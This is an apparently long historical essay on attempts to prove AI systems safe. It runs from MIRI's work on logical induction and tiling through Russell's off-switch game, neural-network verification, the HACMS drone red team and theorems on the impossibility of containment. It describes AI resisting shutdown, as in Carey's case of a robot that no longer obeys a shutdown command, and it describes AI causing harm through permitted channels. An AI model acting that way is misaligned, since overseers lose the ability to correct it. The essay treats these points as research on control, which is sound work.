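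Steinhardt thought a capable AI would have to be robust anyway. He said the brain has no small central part that makes the decisions, and that it keeps working after losing a piece. Amodei suggested that many AIs that might have ended the world would first make some basic mistake about the world, and so would not work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe.

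According to a summary that all the participants approved (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt also thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. He has been right so far. That does not mean statistical tests can show how a system will behave once it has abilities it lacked during the tests, and nobody in the conversation had an answer to Yudkowsky on that point.

Holden Karnofsky favored leaving many of the hardest problems until better AI tools could help. Yudkowsky feared that there would be no time left by then. AI systems now write formal proofs on a scale impossible in 2013, but mostly about mathematics and ordinary software.

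In a follow-up conversation in January 2014, summarized in MIRI (2014), Steinhardt advised Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to present AI safety to other researchers differently. He suggested starting with poorly engineered systems that had caused harm and the growing use of autonomous systems that must not have serious software errors. Muehlhauser said he had once drafted an article along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people did not like the approach.

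### Logical induction

MIRI's most important result on self-trust came from replacing proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, as if the reasoner had already worked out everything that follows from its axioms. A logical inductor instead revises its probabilities as a slow process of deduction supplies new theorems.

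A logical inductor treats its probabilities as market prices. If it gives a statement about some distant digit of π a probability of 0.1, a trader can buy a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and his colleagues derived all its other properties from this condition.

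One of these properties is that the inductor expects its later probabilities to equal its current ones on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains why a reasoner with this property might still not trust its future judgement. Suppose a reasoner gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5 today and thinks it is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow. The average is 0.5, so it expects no net change. But it might also believe that the conjecture is false if tomorrow's probability is 0.9 and true if it is 0.1. Its probabilities would still be consistent, but it would expect its future judgement to be wrong.

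A further theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above p, is at least about p. For example, if we condition on tomorrow's probability for the conjecture being above 0.8, today's probability for it is at least about 0.8.

The word "about" is necessary because some statements refer to the inductor's own probabilities. Let S be the statement "tomorrow's probability for S will be below 0.5". If the inductor could suppose that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 0.49, S would be true under that supposition, so the inductor would have to give S a probability near 1 instead of 0.49. The theorem avoids this conflict by giving the inductor only slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities. When tomorrow's probability is close to 0.5, that information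 is not enough to determine whether it is below 0.5.

Logical induction therefore gives a reasoner a kind of trust in its future conclusions that, by Löb's theorem, an agent relying only on proofs in T cannot have. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the organisation's big open problems. But the theorems describe long-run behaviour without a useful limit on how long it might take to appear, and the known algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical. The theorems also concern a reasoner's beliefs about its own later beliefs, and do not show that an agent will keep its goals or when it should trust a successor with a different design.

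### MIRI's change of direction and later work on tiling

In 2016 MIRI began dividing its research time between this programme and a new one, led by Jessica Taylor, on AI systems that use machine learning. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would come before technical research. MIRI had come to think that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to align advanced AI in time, and it wanted governments to stop companies from building it. MIRI changed its priorities because AI was advancing so fast, not because anyone had solved the Löbian obstacle or shown that it could be ignored.

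Abram Demski, who had questioned Goertzel about the Goal Evaluator in 2010, kept working on tiling. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) described self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

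Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have chosen to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. This removes one common reason for self-modification. An ordinary agent may threaten to retaliate against an attack, but once the attack has happened, retaliating only leaves it worse off. If it foresees this, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that it must retaliate. An updateless agent doesn't need the rewrite, because it would carry out the threat anyway if making it was a good policy.

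The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another in which the agent stays unmodified but behaves exactly as the modified version would have. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may still do so when it is indifferent.

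Demski and colleagues admit that this involves little trust. The agent settles everything in advance with one enormous calculation, so its later versions have no real decisions to make, and nobody could build a powerful AI that worked this way. Their second theorem is for an agent that chooses each action separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now and get $5 instead of $10. It would do better if it rewrote itself to choose green.

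The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the agent "believes its own decisions are good", which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for assumptions that would make the agent reason more realistically about its later decisions, and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

Other researchers have adopted more modest goals because of this obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a model of self-improvement in which an AI needs only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period, rather than full certification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the work on tiling alongside new limits on what an AI can verify about changes to itself.

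Demski is now using the same mathematics to study when people should trust an AI. In the plan he offered to trainees at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI, and the aim is to work out when the first should trust the second. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he hopes the answer will eventually provide advice for engineers who build language models, and in the meantime he is trying to guess what that advice would be.

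## Verification in mainstream AI research, 2015 to 2023

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter from the institute that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Those who commented on the research agenda behind the letter included Hibbard and Muehlhauser as well as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The wider field was now discussing proofs of AI safety, which had until then been discussed mostly on mailing lists and at MIRI.

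### The research priorities of 2015

The agenda's first author was Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, divided the technical work into four areas:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
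- Validity: making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) gives the form of a proof about an agent: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, the agent's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Such a proof may not protect people if φ is false or ψ is wrong. The paper's example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable"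 to compare it with.

A robot's designers know only part of the environment it will meet, so Russell and colleagues suggested proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. If the system also learns, statistical theory can sometimes put an upper bound on how often it will be wrong. But, as Yudkowsky had objected in 2013, most such bounds assume independent trials drawn from the same distribution, and they can require impractically many examples.

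"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) listed the verification of systems that modify themselves many times among the long-term problems. It cited MIRI's work on the obstacle posed by Gödel's theorem, and said it was "not yet clear whether or how this problem can be overcome".

A longer companion document for people seeking grants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, had a section on goal stability that included the Löbian obstacle and Tegmark's example of the AI that discovers there are no souls. It also suggested looking for evidence in people, for instance in whether children keep their values as their mental abilities grow.

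The survey also raised the possibility that formal verification would still be too expensive when somebody was close to building a superintelligence. In that case, the most useful work might be ordinary, such as making programming languages report an error when a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it. Such faults can go unnoticed in testing and appear only when a system runs for longer or on a larger scale.

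### Russell's provably beneficial AI

Russell's main proposal was to change the objective that machines are given. AI researchers had usually designed machines to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot state their objectives completely. He proposed instead that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should be uncertain at first what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. He called such a machine "provably beneficial".

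The mathematical version is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot both try to maximise the same payoff, but only the person knows how to calculate it. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to the preferences the person might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches the person act.

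In an example from Russell's book, Harriet wants paperclips and staples, and Robbie the robot does not know which she values more. A paperclip is worth 53 cents to her and a staple 47. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then Robbie can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.06. But Robbie would infer from this that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of $48.76. If she makes one of each, Robbie can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, for a total of $51. So in the best solution, Harriet chooses her actions partly to teach Robbie what she values, and Robbie interprets them with that in mind.

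Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot reduces to a known type of planning problem with hidden information. The robot is provably beneficial in the sense that, if both follow such a pair and the robot is free to do nothing, the person can expect to do at least as well as without the robot.

The same four researchers used a second model, the off-switch game, to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), and

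average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the robot's other two options, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the plan if U = −10. The robot therefore has its own reason to leave the switch working, much like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treated a programmer's objection as evidence.

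The theorem assumes that the person makes the right decision. If the person errs 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still better than acting. If the person errs more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. The robot also needs an accurate model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Someone who loses a game of chess played losing moves, but probably did not want to lose.

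The main objection is that the robot may become too certain to keep deferring to the person, a problem Yudkowsky called "fully updated deference". If, after long observation, the robot is 99% sure that U = 10 and knows that the person errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. This does little harm if the robot is right. But in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which the programmers had made a mistake in the formula for the person's possible preferences. The robot became confident of something false and no longer had any incentive to obey a shutdown command.

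Russell wanted the robot to begin with beliefs broad enough to include the person's real preferences. That would help, but someone must still write down those beliefs and the rule for learning from behaviour correctly. Under Russell's approach, designers no longer have to specify what people want, but they must specify how people's behaviour reveals it. This may be easier, but a mistake can disable the off switch, the safeguard people would then need. The theorems are also about idealised players, and nobody has proved that a large AI system plays an assistance game in this way.

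### Three obstacles to verified AI

While Russell worked on the objective, specialists in formal methods asked what it would take to verify the AI systems that companies were already building. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, also at Berkeley, published *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 and revised it in 2022. They started from the usual verification problem, showing that a system S in an environment E satisfies a property Φ, and explained why AI makes S, E and Φ all hard to write down.

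For a self-driving car, E includes other drivers and pedestrians, and the designers may not know which facts about them matter. The seL4 proof holds whatever other programs do, but no car could be proved safe if other drivers may do anything, including ram it. Seshia and his colleagues proposed working out which assumptions about the surroundings the proof needs and having the car monitor them as it drives. If one fails, the car can switch to a simpler, more cautious controller.

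The difficulty of writing the specification Φ is clearest in perception, because nobody has a formula that determines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Seshia and his colleagues therefore recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole car and deriving from this how accurate the vision system has to be. The specification might require, for example, that the car always stay a certain distance from other objects, which engineers know how to define. But the proof still needs a model of how real pedestrians appear to the camera, so part of the problem moves from Φ to the environment model E.

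The system to be verified, S, is hard to analyze because it is produced by training and may have millions of parameters that no programmer chose. If it continues to learn, it may also change after the proof is finished. Seshia and his colleagues proposed reasoning about a simpler mathematical description that covers everything the network could do. They also called for faster verification tools and for methods that build systems to be correct from the start.

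### How to verify a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks, the neuron first applies a function called ReLU, which replaces any negative total with 0. Training sets the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters.

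Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. It has two neurons,

h<sub>1</sub> = max(x, 0) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(−x, 0),

and its output is y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A checker that tracks ranges finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, and it has to return "unknown". As with x − x, it has lost the link between two uses of the same x.

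The checker can recover by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is between −1 and 0, then h<sub>1</sub> is 0 and h<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then h<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 1 and h<sub>2</sub> is 0, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

In each case, every neuron is fixed as either "off", and outputs 0, or "on", and passes its total along unchanged, so the whole network is a linear formula. But n neurons can be on or off in up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A practical tool has to settle most of them without checking each one.

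Guy Katz and four colleagues published Reluplex, an early tool for verifying neural networks, in 2017. It delayed splitting a neuron into cases until it had to. They tested it on the 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property they checked was that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

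Katz and his colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore solve a huge range of other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows of one. Researchers often made the further assumption that the worst cases of such problems need exponential time, usually based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The NP-completeness proof does not depend on that hypothesis.

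The tools have improved greatly since Reluplex, as an annual competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found inputs that violate the other 47. The best tools still calculate bounds and split cases, but they use tighter bounds than plain ranges and run on graphics processors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the AI programming assistant Claude Code write most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months.

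The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, which concerned changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Each property guarantees only that small changes to one particular picture will not change the network's answer, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the network recognises pedestrians.

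A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Today's language models are transformers, whose parts multiply and rescale one another's outputs in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the competition's test on image-recognising transformers deliberately made the networks small, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but it lost points on ten problems elsewhere in the competition for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

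The competition did not require tools to supply a proof, so nobody could easily check ACT's result. It counted "the property holds" as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample, and the designers of the transformer test had removed most cases with easily found counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. They also note that many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

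Designers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, as Wilson had wanted them to in 2005, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 84% of a standard set of small pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correct under very slight changes to the pixels. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

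Verification is much less advanced for language. The competition's language test checks whether a classifier recognises, for example, that a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, however the user phrases the question. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes this list as input. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false.

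*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text could change the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor of two. Random tests with this factor found no false guarantees in 450 cases, most of them on a smaller model, but these tests don't prove that the factor is always large enough. At one size of change, the method could give a guarantee for only 40% of the samples.

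By comparison, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the competition's transformers. Faster tools may narrow this gap, but researchers would still have to write a property worth proving as a formula. They can't do that as easily for "the answer does not mislead the user" as for "the next word stays the same".

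### HACMS and the hackers

Engineers can also leave a component unverified and prove that it cannot damage the rest of the system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that began in 2012 and aimed to protect vehicles from remote hacking. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

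The programme first gave a "Red Team" of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it reject its operator's commands, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, much of it in a new programming language that rules out common errors in the use of memory. They proved three main properties of the new system:

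- No part of it misuses memory, which is how many attacks begin.
- It discards every message that is malformed or does not come from an authorised sender.
- Every proper message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect on the motors.

The last property does not cover messages that an enemy jams before they arrive. The proofs also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft. The Red Team had another six weeks, again with all the code and documents, and could not break in.

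To make the second phase harder and more realistic, the researchers added a camera application running on Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system, and gave the Red Team full control of the Linux part from the start. They used seL4 to separate Linux from the critical software. After six weeks the Red Team had found no way out of the Linux part. In one test they destroyed the camera application from inside while the quadcopter was flying, but the aircraft flew on normally. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

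Later the researchers added a verified "geofence", a program that overrides any command that would take the helicopter outside a set area. In a final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside that area despite hostile software loaded by a dishonest mechanic and a camera that arrived with hostile software installed.

Fisher and colleagues worked on the programme for DARPA and had an interest in its success. Hackers who fail in six weeks might also succeed in a year. But the test was demanding, because the hackers knew everything about the system and started from inside it. The results support the claim that proofs can stop real attackers when the proofs' assumptions hold.

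Fisher and colleagues drew two practical lessons that also apply to AI. The first was to write a program and its proof together, because this is much easier than verifying existing code. A trained neural network is usually an extreme case of existing code, since nobody designed its parameters with a proof in mind. The second was to verify only the parts that protect the rest. The guaranteed safe AI proposals of 2024 applied the same idea to powerful AI.

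The geofence could contain a hostile camera application because its designers could define the permitted area exactly and the aircraft could measure its own position. The application also had no legitimate way to steer. An AI that people allow to steer, or whose advice they follow, could do harm through the channels it is supposed to use, even with a proof that it cannot escape its partition.

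## Impossibility theorems and what they rule out, 2016 to 2026

While some researchers were proving limits on hostile software and small neural networks, others published theorems that seemed to rule out a proof of safety for powerful AI. Posters on the SL4 mailing list had repeatedly raised the halting problem, usually as a quick objection. From 2016 it appeared in papers with definitions and proofs, so readers can check exactly what follows from it.

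### Yampolskiy and the worst case

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects, whether they are people, programs, communities or superintelligences. He introduced the term "unverifiability" for the limits on what they can establish, and suggested that people working on software and AI verification cite the paper for it.

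Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, went much further and concluded that nobody can solve the problem of controlling advanced AI. The best people can hope for, he wrote, is "Safer AI, but ultimately not 100% Safe AI". He complained that safety researchers assumed they could solve the problem, whereas computer scientists normally check first whether a problem is known to be unsolvable. The version he posted the following month, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), lists Legg's argument about the unprovability of Friendly AI among its sources.

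Yampolskiy's conclusion concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chose it because anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. But being unable to control the hardest system doesn't imply that easier ones are uncontrollable too. He accepted that people can verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left the cases in between for future work. Those are the cases that matter for provably safe AI, because its designers would deliberately restrict the system to prove something about it.

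Yampolskiy also quoted Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, which warned that anyone who calls Friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind: "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier."

### A checker for harm

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and four colleagues produced the best-known theorem of this kind. They posted a first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, in July 2016, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in January 2021.

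*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, people would need a control strategy that blocks R when it would harm humans and otherwise lets it run. The strategy would depend on a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns whether R would harm humans when run on D.

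"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" proves that no computable function, Harm, can decide for all programs and inputs whether a program will harm humans. The proof uses the same construction as Rice's theorem, with harming humans as the property to be decided. A program that runs another program T on input I and then harms humans is harmful exactly if T stops on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

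So no single function is right about every pair (R, D). But for any one pair, one of two trivial functions is right, either the one that always returns "true" or the one that always returns "false". Knowing which is the hard part and requires a proof about R, which the theorem does not rule out.

Alfonseca and colleagues extended their argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data. But a system that can run any program is not itself an arbitrary program. The seL4 kernel, for example, runs whatever software people load onto it, and the proofs about the kernel hold regardless of what that software does.

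Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but rejected it because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argued that a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input, and that its makers would write it in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. The language is no obstacle, since people verify programs in ordinary languages such as C, which are Turing-complete for practical purposes. The input is a more serious obstacle, because nobody has a formal model of the world in which to define "harm". But that difficulty would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

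They wrote that the best case in practice is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't follow either, because a sound checker can return "unknown" instead of a wrong answer.

They illustrated how hard such problems are with a case that has since been solved. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever and nobody could prove that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof. The example now shows that people can solve a case that looked hard, even though no program can solve the problem for every size.

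### The reply from Cambridge

The press release for the 2021 paper was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which readers could easily take to cover every machine anyone might build. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had seen the paper described this way in many popular accounts and thought a correction was needed.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) pointed out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write their code to be easier to verify.

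CSER also addressed the assumption about universal machines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people carry out programs that serve some purpose. Engineers could similarly build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

CSER was right about the logic, and this answers the claim that the theorem makes safety research pointless. The suggestion about subroutines is harder to put into practice now than it was in 2021, because people use AI agents largely to write and run new programs. Engineers can still confine such programs to a partition, as DARPA's researchers did with the camera application, and prove properties of the partition. But the developers of today's leading models do not choose the program in the sense CSER had in mind, because training sets the parameters. CSER conceded that people may be unable to predict in practice what a complex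 program will do, and called this a serious potential source of risk.

### Traits that depend on speed

Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, questioned whether Rice's theorem, which covers only input-output behaviour, applies to traits such as being contained or moral. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) defined a trait more broadly, as any set of Turing machines. He called a trait "semantic" if, whenever one machine has it, so does every other machine that computes the same function. Never outputting a number above 10 is an example. He called all other traits "syntactic", such as having 100 states, which a checker can decide by counting.

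Fox proved that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic trait. He then argued that the traits people want in an AI are probably syntactic because they involve speed. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would hesitate to call it intelligent. Similarly, if a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren had one second to choose between going over a cliff and hitting someone, an algorithm that was still computing when the bus went over would not have behaved morally.

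Any machine can be made slower without changing the function it computes, for example by adding a pointless loop. A trait that includes a time limit therefore can't be semantic, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. Fox also thought containment was syntactic, because a machine might write a secret into its working memory and then erase it, so that an observer could read the secret although it never appears in the output.

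Fox concluded only that it is an open question whether any of these traits is decidable. His claims about speed are conjectures because nobody has a formal definition of intelligence or morality.

He found a gap in the argument, but a small change to the usual construction closes much of it. Suppose A is a fast, harmless AI program and T is any program. We can write a new program that, given an input of n symbols, first runs T for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the new program does something harmful. Otherwise it does what A would do. The new program is only slightly slower than A, and it is harmless on every input if and only if T never stops. So if the time limit leaves room for the extra steps, a checker that could always determine whether a program is both fast and harmless would solve the halting problem. The argument would not work if input length were limited, because there would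 then be only finitely many cases to check.

### Building from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Gabriel Melo and three colleagues at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology accept the impossibility theorem and ask what designers can do instead. They assume that somebody has already written a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. They acknowledge that this sets aside the problem of specifying what people want.

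By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every AI model, whether J would approve all its outputs. But designers can start with a finite set of components they have proved acceptable and combine them only through operations proved to keep the result acceptable. They can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it is acceptable.

They would have to choose the operations carefully. Suppose every output must lie between 0 and 10, and two components both obey this rule. A system that outputs the larger of their two results also obeys it, but one that adds the results could output 20.

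Melo and colleagues also require the system always to halt. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and apply J to each result. A language model agent, which chooses one action after another in a loop, might never stop, so they propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

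They wanted the limits to be small enough to check in practice, and suggested a bound on the order of 2<sup>80</sup> instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Checking 2<sup>80</sup> cases would still take two weeks on a billion machines that each checked a billion cases per second.

The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but halting alone does not resolve the undecidability. The program that combines A and T always halts if A does, yet no checker can decide for every such program whether it is harmless. The question becomes decidable only if the inputs also have a limited length, as they do for a fixed network. Melo and colleagues note that guaranteed halting does not guarantee alignment, and that someone could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

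Their most practical idea is to run J while the AI operates. If J rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that J is known to accept. This works for any model that always stops, even a huge network that nobody understands, and it needs no proof about the model. DARPA's geofence protected the helicopter in much the same way.

The idea also shows how little Rice's theorem restricts some guarantees. Let M be any program that always stops and outputs a number, and consider

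min(max(M(x), 0), 10).

The new program's result always lies between 0 and 10. If M's results were already always in that range, the new program behaves exactly as M did. No program can decide for every such M whether its results always stay in the range, but anyone can convert any M into a program whose results do, without losing any acceptable behaviour.

The guarantee is limited by J, which evaluates one input and one output at a time. An agent might do harm through a thousand small payments, each of which J would accept.

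### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California proved a theorem of a different form. According to Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They gave these words strict meanings:

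- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance of solving the problem too.

The proof is easiest to follow for a system A that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. People give A a program and ask whether the program always stops. We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. G loops forever if A answers that G stops, and stops if A gives any other answer.

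If A answered "it stops", G would run forever and the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives that answer. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can follow this short proof, but A can't give the correct answer, so it is not an AGI by the definition.

The theorem shows that for every safe and trusted system there is some problem of this kind, which depends on the system. Engineers could build a new system that answers correctly about G, but someone could then write a similar program for the new system. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that this is a worst-case result and that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

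The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that this was not their aim. The person in the proof has an extra premise, that A makes no false claims. The same argument applies to a human expert if a program asks the expert whether it will stop and then does the opposite. Anyone who trusted the expert could work out that the program stops, but the expert could never correctly say so, and by this standard would lack human-level ability despite being perfectly reliable.

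*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the 2026 conference version, renamed safety "accuracy" and AGI "human-level reasoning", and defined trust relative to a particular set of people. The new names are much better. Under the old definition, an AI that made only true claims would count as safe even if it helped somebody build a weapon, and so would one that answered "don't know" to everything.

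The conference version also extends the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself. Another theorem requires only that A's estimate of the probability that a program stops be within 0.25 of the true value whenever A doesn't abstain. Even then, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which A always abstains.

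Some of the results also hold for finite problems, so unlike Turing's theorem they do not depend on unlimited memory. For an AI system A and any number of steps N, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that does not stop within N steps. Someone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, however large N is, but A has to run for almost N steps before it can give the answer.

Anyone who wanted to run only AI systems that come with a proof could accept these theorems, since a sound checker already has to answer "unknown" about some programs. Also, nobody needs G for its own sake, though Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs which call the AI judging them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

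### Systems that rewrite themselves

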